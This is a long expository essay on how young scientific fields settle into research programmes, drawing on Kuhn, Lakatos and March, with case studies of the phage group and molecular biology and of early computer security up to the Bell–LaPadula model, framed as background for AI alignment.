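# How young scientific fields settle into research programmes, and what this means for AI alignment

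## What it means for a field to be pre-paradigmatic

A scientific field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers still disagree about its basic questions, methods and standards of success. Many fields begin with rival schools that start from different assumptions, and some of these fields later organise around shared problems. Molecular biology, computer security, climate modelling and machine learning went through some version of this change. AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, is a younger field, and its researchers disagree about whether it is pre-paradigmatic.

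The vocabulary of paradigms comes mostly from Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science. Kuhn spent 1958–59 among social scientists and was surprised by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to these questions, but they seldom argued about them. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) attributed the difference to what he called paradigms, which are past achievements that a community of researchers treats, for a time, as its model of a good problem and a good solution.

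### From rival schools to normal science

Before Newton, no single view of light prevailed. *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn's chapter on how fields settle, lists some of the competing views. Some writers took light to be particles leaving bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction between the medium and something the eye gives off. Each school gave most weight to the observations its own theory explained best, and made ad hoc adjustments to explain the rest or left them for later. With no common ground to take for granted, each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations, and writers used their books to argue with other schools as much as to examine nature. Kuhn counted these writers as scientists who made real contributions, but he judged their combined output "something less than science".

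Without an agreed view of what matters, every fact looks relevant. Seventeenth-century compilers of facts about heat recorded heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which nobody could connect with any theory for a long time. Early observers also left out details that turned out to be important. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. The writers ignored the bounce because it looked mechanical, but later electricians recognised it as electrical repulsion.

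Electricity is also Kuhn's best example of how such a period ends. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group treated attraction and friction as the basic phenomena. Another gave repulsion equal standing, and a few others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which helped them explain conduction but little else. But the fluid theorists' idea of bottling the fluid led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the field, although his theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn thought this was typical. In his view, a theory becomes a paradigm by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that researchers already consider acute, and most of its expected success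 is still to come.

Kuhn used the term "normal science" for work that solves problems within an accepted paradigm without reopening its foundations. Researchers measure known quantities more exactly, compare the theory with observation in new areas, and work out implications that are still unclear. Between about 1740 and 1780, electricians stopped defending first principles in every publication, and short articles for colleagues began to replace books for the educated public. Working from an accepted theory also helped researchers make discoveries. People who had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. Coulomb found his law with apparatus built to measure the force between point charges, and he had reason to build it because he already accepted that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

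Kuhn conceded that researchers doing normal science often fail to see what does not fit the paradigm, and that they are often intolerant of new theories. He defended their narrow focus because it leads them to study some part of nature in a depth nobody would otherwise attempt. He also argued that they notice when the paradigm stops working and begin to behave differently.

Some researchers never adopt their field's new paradigm. The Abbé Nollet was the most influential electrician on the Continent in the mid-eighteenth century, but by Franklin's account he lived to be the last of his school except for one pupil. Kuhn wrote that the profession then ignores such people, and that historically many of them stayed in philosophy departments. This is an example of displacement, where researchers lose posts, funding, publication or attention because the settled field no longer rewards their approach.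 Kuhn gives displacement a paragraph and a footnote in the chapter, and does not ask there what the field might lose along with these researchers.

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn revised part of this account and said that the early schools have paradigms too. When a field matures, it gains a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies puzzles a capable researcher can expect to solve. A pre-paradigmatic field may therefore have many standards, each of which applies to only one school.

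### Research programmes, progressive and degenerating

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Kuhn had described scientists' loyalties without giving any way to judge them. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he objected that if a scientific revolution is only a change of commitment, nobody can tell progress from decay. He proposed judging whole research programmes, which are sustained lines of work with fixed core assumptions and an agreed list of next problems.

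A programme has a hard core, which its researchers refuse to give up. For Newtonians, this was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, such as those about the masses and positions of the planets or the bending of light in the atmosphere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that the core and belt produce predictions together, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the combination is false, and the researchers choose to blame the belt. If a planet strays from its predicted path, for example, a Newtonian looks for an unseen body pulling on it.

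Anyone could protect any doctrine in this way, so Lakatos added a test. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that no one would have expected from its predecessors or rivals, and if some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to fit facts already known, or if its new predictions fail. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would reappear, and it returned as predicted after both men had died. Lakatos's favourite contrast was Marxism, whose adherents expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society and, when it happened in Russia instead, adjusted their theory to explain it.

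He also asked for patience. A young programme may need decades before it predicts anything, a degenerating one can recover, and researchers can honestly stay with it as long as its record remains public. This gives exploratory work time, but it also makes the test much easier for a historian to apply than for a funder deciding in a programme's fifth year whether to renew a grant.

### Exploration and execution

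How quickly a group should commit itself is a separate problem, and its best-known treatment comes from the study of organisations. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, contrasted exploration (search, variation, experimentation, discovery) with exploitation (refinement, efficiency, implementation, execution). In research, exploration is work to find out which questions, concepts or methods are worth pursuing, and execution is work that carries out an agenda whose questions and methods are already fixed. This distinction matches Kuhn's only loosely, since he allowed that some normal science, such as extending a theory to neighbouring phenomena, resembles exploration.

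March argued that exploration tends to lose out, even where nobody opposes it, because its returns are less certain and arrive later. Each success at a familiar activity also makes people better at it, which makes the next success more likely and the alternatives less attractive. A group can therefore become so skilled at an inferior method that it passes over a better one.

He illustrated a related danger with a simulation. Reality has 30 features, each either +1 or −1, which nobody observes directly. Fifty people start with random beliefs about every feature (+1, −1, or 0 for no opinion), and the organisation has an official code that starts with no opinions. In each period, a person who differs from the code on a feature adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁, unless the code has no view. The code learns from the people who are right about more features than it is. If, among them,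 those who disagree with the code on a feature outnumber those who agree by *k*, the code changes on that feature with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Beliefs converged until everyone shared the same view of every feature, accurate or not. When people adopted the code quickly, they agreed sooner but knew less on average at the end. The best results came when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it, because the code can improve only by copying people who differ from it, and people who adopt it quickly soon stop differing. A scientific field has no official code, and its members can run experiments, which March's fifty people cannot. The simulation shows that early agreement can leave a group knowing less, but not how large this effect is in any real field.

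### Agreement, growth and correct answers

Someone who calls a field mature may mean that its researchers agree, that it has acquired journals and funding, or that it has got things right. Any one of these can be true of a field without the others.

Eighteenth-century opticians agreed, following Newton, that light consists of material particles, and they looked for the pressure that such particles should exert. Their agreement was genuine and gave people useful work to do, but nineteenth-century physicists abandoned the particle theory for a wave theory. Lakatos argued more generally that no degree of commitment to a belief makes it knowledge.

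Institutions are an even weaker sign that a field has a paradigm. Kuhn observed that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum had usually arrived with a field's first paradigm, but only until they gained a prestige of their own. After that, researchers could seek and get them without having agreed on a paradigm. He also exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need. This exemption matters for computer security and AI alignment, where outside need has always been a reason to hire people and found institutes.

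Scholars disagree about whether consensus has to come before rapid discovery. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) contrasts Kuhn, who held that consensus makes rapid discovery possible, with the sociologist Randall Collins, who thought that each feeds the other. In Collins's account, new instruments made fresh discoveries so plentiful that scientists lost interest in contesting old ones. The paper adds that having a paradigm has become a mark of status, dividing the "hard" sciences from the "soft". Researchers therefore have a motive to present their field as settled. But they can also benefit from calling it pre-paradigmatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes that disciplines with competing schools could appeal to Kuhn's pre-paradigm stage to claim that they were young sciences, with the prestige and funding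 that follow.

### Discovery and outside pressure

Franklin's theory spread because it explained the Leyden jar. Researchers can also converge because somebody with power over them wants them to. Lakatos gives brutal examples, in which the Catholic Church banned Copernicus's theory in 1616 and the Soviet Communist Party declared Mendelian genetics pseudoscientific and persecuted its advocates. Modern pressure is usually much milder. A funder may pay for one approach, a regulator may write one definition of the problem into a standard that products must meet, or a community may adopt a benchmark (a shared task with fixed data and a score for ranking methods) whose score reviewers come to expect. In each case, researchers have reason to conform even if the favoured approach explains nothing.

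Kuhn admits in his preface that he says almost nothing about social and economic conditions, though he thought the need for a better calendar had helped turn a mere anomaly in astronomy into a crisis by Copernicus's time. His account is therefore incomplete for a field that settles under outside pressure, because he explains little about how that pressure acts.

The two routes often mix. Funders sometimes back a method because it works, and a benchmark can be how people find out that it works. Two questions help separate the routes. Did the winning approach solve a problem that rival schools had already recognised, before the money or the rule arrived? And would researchers keep using it if the incentive went away? Outside pressure need not be harmful. Kuhn quoted Francis Bacon's remark that truth comes more readily from error than from confusion. Researchers who share a mistaken definition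 can discover together that it is mistaken, provided that someone remains free to publish that finding.

### Objections to Kuhn's scheme

The oldest complaint about paradigms is that nobody can say exactly what one is. The philosopher Masterman, in *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), pointed out that Kuhn defined the word in several ways. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, reports that she counted twenty-one, though Kuhn remembered her count as twenty-two. His 1969 postscript cut the senses to two. A "disciplinary matrix" is everything a community shares, from equations to values, and an "exemplar" is a concrete solved problem that newcomers learn from and imitate. He also admitted that his definitions were circular, since a paradigm was what a community shared and a community was the people who shared a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, by who attends the same conferences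 and cites whom, and only then looking for what its members have in common. Masterman, a friendly critic, saw a strength that others missed, which is that a paradigm can guide work before there is any theory. That makes the idea usable for engineering fields, where a working technique often comes before a theory.

A more damaging objection is that Kuhn's account doesn't fit much of the history of science. O'Malley and Boucher (2005), in *Paradigm change in evolutionary microbiology*, point out that Kuhn took his cases from physics and chemistry, that historians of science have seldom adopted his framework, and that many episodes fall between normal science and revolution. Biology fits the framework badly, since the discovery of DNA's structure transformed the subject without a preceding crisis. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that even in ordinary periods scientists revise their basic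 ideas more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn supposed.

Other critics pointed to fields that seem to have several paradigms at once. Kuhn thought this was possible but rare. When pressed on theories of matter, which scientists had disagreed about for centuries, he replied that many different communities used these theories as tools, and that even one community need not agree about everything. For example, chemists in the early nineteenth century all worked with combining weights but disputed, sometimes vehemently, whether atoms existed. This is a good reply, but it weakens Kuhn's scheme, because saying that a field has a paradigm now means little unless we specify what its members agree on and what they have left open.

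Scientists also use Kuhn to explain opposition to their own work, and they can do so even when they are wrong. Carl Woese, whose gene comparisons split bacteria-like organisms into two major groups, thought the people resisting his interpretation were those with the most to lose. He told an interviewer that he had read Kuhn, "so I knew exactly what was going on".

O'Malley and Boucher found that Kuhn's scheme may capture the pattern of a scientific change while explaining little about how the change happens, but they still recommend it as "an initial investigative probe". Used this way, Kuhn's stages are a list of things to look for in a field, and it is also informative when some are missing. With Lakatos and March added, the list can be reduced to four questions to ask about each case.

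1. What settled? It may have been a theory, a technique, a definition of the problem or only a way of keeping score, and researchers who agree on one of these may still disagree on the rest.
2. What caused it? The candidates are a result that solved a recognised problem and an outside party that rewarded agreement, and where both were present their order matters.
3. Who left or was pushed out? Converts, people who moved to another field and people whom colleagues stopped reading are different cases, and only some of them appear in a field's own histories.
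4. What did researchers later find that the field had missed? The answer may take decades to appear, as it did for the particles of light, and for a field that settled recently there may be no answer yet.

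## Molecular biology: founders who declared the main problems solved

Molecular biology explains heredity and other functions of living cells by the structure of large molecules, above all DNA and proteins. By the early 1960s its researchers agreed on what genes are made of, how cells copy them and, in outline, how cells use them to make proteins. Several of the researchers most responsible for this agreement then concluded that the important work was nearly over, and moved to subjects where nobody yet knew which questions to ask.

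Many of these founders came from the phage group, a loose network of researchers who studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Its leader was Max Delbrück, a German physicist who moved to the United States in 1937.

### Looking for new physics in the gene

Delbrück came to biology through the physicist Niels Bohr, whose principle of complementarity holds that physicists need some pairs of descriptions, such as wave and particle, that no single experiment can show together. *Mathematics, Biology, and Physics* traces Delbrück's interest to Bohr's speculation that the principle might also apply to the relation between physics and biology. Delbrück long hoped that it did, and *Life is physics* (2010) cites a 1949 essay in which he suggested that biology might exhibit phenomena beyond quantum mechanics.

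Erwin Schrödinger, another founder of quantum physics, brought the idea to a wide audience in his short book *What Is Life?* (1944). Genes are so small that the random motion of atoms ought to disrupt them, yet a distinctive lip can run in a family for centuries. Schrödinger inferred that a gene must be a very stable molecule whose varied parts form a code. He also thought that living matter probably involves "other laws of physics" not yet known. Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, thought that this romantic prospect, more than anything else in the book, drew physicists into biology (*Waiting for the Paradox*, 1966). He thought that professional biologists had taken little notice of Schrödinger.

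Phage workers never found new laws of physics. By 1961, according to Stent, they more or less understood how DNA copies itself and directs the making of proteins, and the making and breaking of hydrogen bonds seemed to explain it all. The field had succeeded at a problem that its founders chose partly because they hoped ordinary physics could not explain it.

### Seven viruses and a summer course

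A single phage enters a bacterium and about 200 come out half an hour later. Delbrück wanted to know how, because a phage seemed to be the simplest thing that reproduces. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phages in New York, and in 1943 he invited the microbiologist Alfred Hershey to visit. These three formed the core of the group.

Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück negotiated what members called the phage treaty. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) describes it as an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, all of which infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The treaty specified only what to work on and did not commit anyone to a theory of the gene.

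The following year Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. It ran every year for 26 years and trained well over 400 people, from new postdoctoral researchers to established physicists such as Leo Szilard. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in arithmetic with large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. Of about 130 students in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. The field still grew slowly, and eight people attended the first phage meeting, in 1947.

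### Two experiments that others imitated

When researchers expose a culture of bacteria to phage, nearly all the cells die, but a few survive and produce resistant descendants. Contact with the phage might have made these few resistant, or they might already have been resistant through random mutation. Researchers could not check beforehand, because they could identify resistant cells only by exposing them to phage. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) explains that Luria instead proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few sensitive cells, and comparing how many resistant cells each contained at the end.

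If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, so the counts should vary only as much as repeated samples from one culture do, with a variance roughly equal to the mean. If mutation causes resistance, a mutant that arises *g* divisions before the test leaves 2^*g* resistant descendants. Suppose a culture ends with *N* cells, and each cell has a chance *a* of mutating in each round of division. At *g* divisions before the test there were *N*/2^*g* cells, so about *aN*/2^*g* of them mutated, and on average they left *aN* descendants. This average is the same for every round, but the variance is *aN* × 2^*g*, which is far larger for early rounds. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant cells, and an occasional culture should contain a great many.

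Delbrück supplied a full mathematical theory two weeks after Luria wrote to him. The counts fluctuated much more than sampling error could explain. Many bacteriologists had believed that bacteria adapt directly to their surroundings and pass on the change. The result, which Luria and Delbrück published in 1943, was the first real evidence that bacteria inherit through genes, as higher organisms do. Newcomers also learned from it how to infer an event inside a cell by counting colonies on a plate.

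The other model experiment tested which part of the phage carries its heredity. A phage consists of DNA inside a protein coat. DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur, and the coat contains sulphur but almost no phosphorus. In 1952 Hershey and his assistant Martha Chase prepared phages with radioactive phosphorus or radioactive sulphur, let them attach to bacteria, and used a kitchen blender to knock off whatever remained outside. Most of the sulphur came off with the empty coats, while most of the phosphorus stayed in the bacteria, which then produced new phages. *A Century of Bacteriophages* gives the usual conclusion that only the DNA enters the cell and that it is enough to start production. The result persuaded people, although a little protein had also stayed with the cells. Oswald Avery's group at the Rockefeller Institute had already shown in 1944 that purified DNA can transfer a hereditary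 trait between bacteria.

James Watson, a student of Luria's, and Francis Crick, a physicist by training, proposed the double helix the next year. Its two matching strands immediately suggested how a cell could copy a gene.

### How the group grew

In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group as his model of how a specialty forms, and distinguished four stages.

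- A *paradigm group* consists of scientists who have come to see a problem in a similar way, whether or not they know one another.
- In a *network*, pairs and trios of them discuss current work, publish together and recruit.
- A *cluster* knows that it is a group, outsiders recognise it, and it trains students in a few places.
- A *specialty* has regular posts and a regular way of training people to fill them.

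According to Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), Mullins found that biologists working on phages had little systematic contact until 1946, and that more than 40 per cent of the group were physicists. Mullins also found that recruitment peaked in the network stage, but turnover was high and most of the earliest members left. Since the group had no stable core of people, the common viruses, the course and the shared standard of a good experiment must have done much to hold it together.

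Harvey objects that members of the phage group acquired that name only in retrospect, that Mullins is vague about what their paradigm was, and that the content of the science plays almost no part in Mullins's model. He thinks Lakatos's research programmes fit the case better. Delbrück's later career supports the objection about content. In the early 1950s he began studying the senses, using *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. He gathered physicists to work on it and later ran summer workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, but by 1966 the group was still small. He had led the phage group in much the same way, but the results were very different, and *Phycomyces* revealed less about the senses than phage had about heredity.

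In a 1968 article, *That Was the Molecular Biology That Was*, Stent divided the field's history into romantic, dogmatic and academic phases. In the romantic phase researchers searched for paradoxes, and it ended with the discovery of the double helix in 1953. In the dogmatic phase they worked out what the double helix implied, guided by what Crick called the central dogma, that once information has passed into protein it cannot get out again. The academic phase began in the early 1960s, when, as Stent saw it, only the details remained. This phase closely resembles Kuhn's normal science. Stent took it as a reason to leave the field, although Kuhn thought a science goes deepest through such work.

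### Other origins

Much of this story comes from members of the phage group. Stent's 1966 essay, for example, appeared in a volume of their reminiscences. Historians who start elsewhere give the group a smaller role.

*The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) begins with funding and instruments. Warren Weaver, who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, used the term "molecular biology" in 1938 for a broad programme of studying cells with new physical tools. William Astbury's laboratory at Leeds took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA. A narrower field formed around genes and DNA in the 1950s, and Olby considers it contrived to fit the whole history into one molecular revolution.

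The phage group's successes also depended on tools. Hershey and Chase needed radioactive tracers, which phage workers had begun to use only in 1947, according to *When physics meets biology* (2018). Stent himself gave more credit to the plaque assay than to any other single factor, in a 1963 passage quoted in *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means*. In this test, a researcher spreads phages over a layer of bacteria and counts the clear spots, each of which normally starts from one phage.

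Biochemists also have a strong claim to credit. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* credits the revolution to two groups that hardly exchanged information, Delbrück's phage workers and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg, who isolated an enzyme that copies DNA. The discovery of the double helix relied on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and chemical measurements by Erwin Chargaff, neither of whom belonged to the phage group.

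During the war, the Rockefeller Foundation paid half of Delbrück's salary at Vanderbilt University, on condition that he had half his time free for biology. Weaver was backing people and techniques, and nothing in the record suggests that the Foundation favoured DNA over protein as the material of the gene, although its money came before the discoveries and could in principle have influenced what biologists agreed on. The sudden increase in government support that Stent describes came after 1953. Molecular biology therefore seems to have settled mainly because of its discoveries, with patrons who made the research possible and then helped the field grow.

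### Brenner's letter

Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist, worked with Crick at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. He had helped discover messenger RNA, the short-lived copy of a gene that carries its instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. In 1962 Crick and two other scientists at the laboratory won Nobel prizes, and the next year the Council asked how the laboratory wanted to expand over at least the next 15 years. In *Of Worms and Programmes*, the historian Soraya de Chadarevian (1998) shows that this question prompted Brenner and Crick to discuss intensively what to do next.

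In a letter of 5 June 1963 to the laboratory's director, Max Perutz, Brenner wrote that nearly all the "classical" problems of molecular biology had been solved or would be within ten years. Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces the letter. He added that large numbers of biochemists, many of them American, were entering the field and would work out the chemistry of how cells copy and read genes. In 1987 he put it more strongly, recalling his belief that most of molecular biology "had become inevitable". Part of his point was that the remaining results would arrive whether or not he stayed.

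He proposed to study how embryos develop and how nervous systems work. He acknowledged that other molecular biologists had the same idea, and that nobody knew the right experimental approach because nobody had clearly defined the problem. He then asked why molecular biology had succeeded and found three advantages that the new subjects lacked. Geneticists had supplied a simple unit, the idea that one gene makes one enzyme. Phages were a model system that was easy to handle. And researchers had central ideas about DNA and protein structure.

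Brenner could not produce a central idea on demand, but he could look for units and a convenient organism. He was already collecting mutant bacteria that grew at 37°C but not at 44°C, because each mutant that failed to divide at the higher temperature might reveal one step in cell division. He wanted to "microbiologize" higher organisms so that he could study them in the same way. In June he was considering single-celled animals for studying cell division and insects for studying the nervous system, though the insect work would come much later. He also wanted to tame a small many-celled animal for laboratory study but had not chosen one.

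By October, the laboratory's formal proposal to the Council included an appendix on a nematode worm about a millimetre long. It matured in three and a half days, laid up to 200 eggs and lived on bacteria. Most individuals were hermaphrodites that fertilised themselves, and the occasional male allowed researchers to cross strains. The animal had only about a thousand cells, including muscle and nerve.

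The last of these properties mattered most because the problem was undefined. In an animal this small, researchers could hope to identify every cell and trace its ancestry before anyone knew which cells were important. They could then look for mutants and see what had changed. With a larger animal, Brenner would have had to choose which parts to study, and he lacked the theory he needed to choose well.

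### Twenty years of description

The Council's officers objected at first that the project was "pure" biology and would lead the laboratory away from molecular work. Perutz replied that Brenner wanted to make the study of development molecular, and the Council approved the project without much further delay. The laboratory's leaders also regarded the expansion as vital to keeping Brenner, which gave the Council another reason to agree. Watson, however, said he would not have given Brenner any money.

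Brenner examined around sixty species of nematode and chose *Caenorhabditis elegans* instead of the related worm he had proposed. He published its basic genetics in 1974, eleven years after the proposal. John Sulston and colleagues finished tracing the ancestry of every cell in 1983. *The beginning of connectomics* reports that the map of the worm's whole nervous system of 302 nerve cells reached the Royal Society in August 1984, and it appeared in print in 1986. Brenner, Sulston and Robert Horvitz shared a Nobel prize in 2002. *A Transparent Window into Biology* attributes the prize partly to the cell ancestry having become a basis for discovering genes that control development.

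Few scientists could have obtained two decades of support on such terms. Brenner told de Chadarevian that the project would have come to nothing without "basic backbreaking work" by people with no short-term commitments. De Chadarevian attributes this freedom to the laboratory's earlier successes, so the laboratory could get funding for exploratory work because of the reputation it had earned in the settled field.

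The project's guiding idea also turned out to be wrong. Brenner expected genes to contain a programme for development with a logical structure like a computer program's. Stent, who had moved to studying the nervous system of the leech, attacked this as a confusion. He allowed that a gene is a programme for a protein chain, because the order of its parts matches the order of the chain's parts, but he argued that nothing in the genome matches the events in an embryo in this way. He pointed out that forests grow back through predictable stages, though no plant carries a plan of the forest. By 1984 Brenner held a very similar view. The worm's cells divided in a fixed pattern, but he and his colleagues found hardly any rule for it that was shorter than the complete description.

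De Chadarevian argues that the project survived this because it had never depended entirely on the programme idea. Researchers with different questions could still use the maps of cells and nerves. This is a good argument for describing a system thoroughly when a field's concepts are doubtful, but Brenner's success is not enough to generalise from. The French biologist François Jacob tried to establish research on the same worm in Paris and failed, then turned to the mouse and could not get funding for the institute he planned.

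### Was the forecast right?

The October proposal conceded that many details remained but predicted that "no major discovery comparable in importance to that of, say, messenger RNA" lay ahead in the existing field. Four later discoveries tested this prediction.

In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently found reverse transcriptase, an enzyme with which some viruses copy RNA into DNA. Most biologists had assumed that information passes only from DNA to RNA. Crick's dogma, as he first stated it, concerned protein and did not rule out a transfer from RNA to DNA, but the common version did. The finding was about how genetic material is copied, the subject Brenner had expected biochemists to finish working out.

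Recombinant DNA, the joining of DNA from different sources, followed in the early 1970s. It depended on enzymes from the systems that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading phages. *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1* (Asija and Teschke, 2018) points out that researchers discovered those systems in phage-infected cells. A defender of the forecast could exclude recombinant DNA because it is a technique, but further work on the supposedly exhausted organism had still changed what all biologists could do. By 1984, Brenner himself was relying on recombinant DNA and sequencing to find out what the worm's genes produced.

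The founders' clearest mistake concerned split genes. In 1977 the groups of Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that genes can contain long stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA before making protein. These interruptions are common in animals and rare in bacteria. Brenner's letter had said that phages showed all the essential features of how higher organisms copy and express genes. But by concentrating on the organisms that had made the field so productive, biologists had missed a major feature of gene expression in higher organisms. Olby adds that cells can cut and rejoin the RNA differently in different parts of the body, which helps to explain how tissues come to differ. Part of the answer to Brenner's new problem therefore lay in the field he had declared nearly complete.

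RNA interference is a more doubtful counterexample. In 1998 Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues showed in *C. elegans* that double-stranded RNA can silence a matching gene. The finding concerns the control of genes, which Brenner had named in the proposal as the new major problem. It supports his choice of subject and organism at least as much as it counts against his forecast.

Brenner correctly predicted that others would soon solve the remaining classical problems, but he was wrong to expect no more surprises from that work. Biochemists and molecular biologists deciphered the full genetic code within the decade. Leaving was still a good decision, because it depended mainly on what he could add elsewhere. A funder who used his forecast to end work on phages and their enzymes would have done harm.

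### Those who chose to go and those who lost ground

Delbrück began to lose interest in heredity around 1950, before the discovery of the double helix, because he thought phages were "in good hands". Brenner and Stent left later, and Seymour Benzer, another phage researcher, took up fruit fly behaviour. None of them was forced out, and they all had posts, prestige and students. Brenner stayed in the same laboratory and kept his old colleagues and networks. The laboratory soon dropped a plan to hire a trained neurobiologist.

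Other biologists had less choice. Biochemists had mostly paid little attention to the structure of genes, and when they considered how cells make proteins, the best-known favoured a theory in which many enzymes build the protein without a template. In 1968 a report led by John Kendrew, one of the Cambridge Nobel laureates, called for new teaching and for more money for molecular biology in Britain. The report outraged some members of the Biochemical Society. The society's reply was conciliatory but insisted that molecular biology belonged to biochemistry, and one biochemist called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence". Olby's evidence suggests that biochemists lost standing more than work, since they went on to absorb the new results. The older biophysicists, who had explained living matter by the behaviour of large aggregates of molecules, did worse. The molecular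 school almost entirely replaced them, using techniques the biophysicists had developed.

Félix d'Herelle, one of the discoverers of phages, hoped to cure bacterial diseases with them. *Deep Reads* notes that he had no affinity for the geneticists who later took over his subject.

Some people considered the questions of embryologists and students of whole organisms secondary. Watson reportedly remarked that there is sociology and everything else is molecular. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied to such views that scientists can profitably study higher levels of organisation long before they understand the lower ones. Stent came to agree about embryos, and by 1985 he was saying that molecular biology had held back the study of development. He had his own objections to the genetic approach, and nobody can observe how embryology would have developed without molecular biology. But de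 Chadarevian writes that developmental biologists replaced embryologists and increasingly adopted molecular methods. She also interviewed a physiologist from the Cambridge laboratory that had become world famous in the 1950s for explaining how nerves conduct signals. The laboratory's members blamed their department's later decline on a failure to "have gone molecular".

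## Computer security: a research programme fixed by a government standard

Computer security, the protection of computers and their data from misuse, became a distinct field of research in the United States in the late 1960s, when the armed forces wanted to handle secret and unclassified work on the same machine. By 1983 its leading researchers had a definition of the problem, a design meant to solve it, and a government standard that graded commercial products against that design. They wrote this programme into the standard when they had few working examples of it, and within about fifteen years most of the field had given it up. Molecular biologists, by contrast, had agreed on their programme because a few experiments answered questions they already cared about.

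### Break-ins that always succeeded

Early computers ran users' programs one at a time. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, so their programs and data shared its memory. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace computer security to this change. Universities mainly wanted to stop one program from overwriting another, but the military also had to stop users from reading each other's data. At a 1967 conference, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified government communications, said that designers must treat every program as hostile. He wanted to confine the critical functions to a small amount of well-tested code, and guessed that this would add no more than 10 per cent to the cost of an operating system.

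Peters already knew the problem well. *Computer Security, Part 2* (Yost, 2016) reports historian Thomas Misa's finding that the NSA and a defence contractor had faced it in their own time-sharing systems some years earlier.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation, chaired a Defense Department task force that extended the rules for classified documents to computers. Under the rule in its 1970 report, a user with secret clearance could read secret, confidential and unclassified files, but not top-secret ones. The task force found this rule hard to enforce, because a program might calculate a weapon's range from data less sensitive than the answer, and operating systems were too large for anyone to test under all conditions. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) emphasises the report's finding that the technology of the time could not protect classified information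 on a machine that uncleared people also used. The Air Force's airlift command wanted such a machine because it occasionally flew secret missions with its ordinary crews and aircraft.

Roger Schell, an Air Force major, complained that Ware's group had listed problems and offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second panel, which produced the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). By then several organisations had paid "tiger teams" to try to break into their systems, and every attempt had succeeded. The panel judged that patching the flaws these teams used would be difficult, expensive and probably futile. A patch removes one flaw without showing how many are left, and an attacker needs only one. Even a team that failed would have shown only that those particular people could not get in. The panel therefore wanted systems whose designers could rule out every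 attack, including those nobody had thought of. It estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year by keeping work at different levels of secrecy apart, and proposed $8 million of research.

### A small program to guard every file

The panel built its plan on two of Schell's ideas, the reference monitor and the security kernel. A reference monitor is a mechanism that must check every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It must also protect itself from tampering and be small and simple enough for people to analyse completely. A security kernel is the software that implements the reference monitor, running directly on the hardware beneath the rest of the operating system. If the kernel works, mistakes elsewhere in the system cannot give anyone access that the kernel forbids, so researchers need to verify only the kernel.

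They also needed an exact statement of what the kernel should enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the non-profit research contractor MITRE, produced the most influential one in 1973. Each file has a level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret), and each program runs with its user's clearance on the same scale. Their two main rules use *L*(*s*) for the clearance of program *s* and *L*(*f*) for the level of file *f*.

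- *No reading up:* *s* may read *f* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*f*).
- *No writing down:* *s* may write to *f* only if *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*f*).

Suppose a computer holds a top-secret war plan and an unclassified lunch menu. The first rule stops a clerk without clearance from reading the plan, while a general can read both files. But the clerk might hide instructions in the general's text editor. The editor runs with the general's clearance, so it could copy the plan into the menu, where the clerk could read it. The second rule blocks this copying. Whenever a program reads file *f*₁ and writes to file *f*₂, the rules together require *L*(*f*₁) ≤ *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*f*₂). Information can therefore move up but not down, even if the program is malicious.

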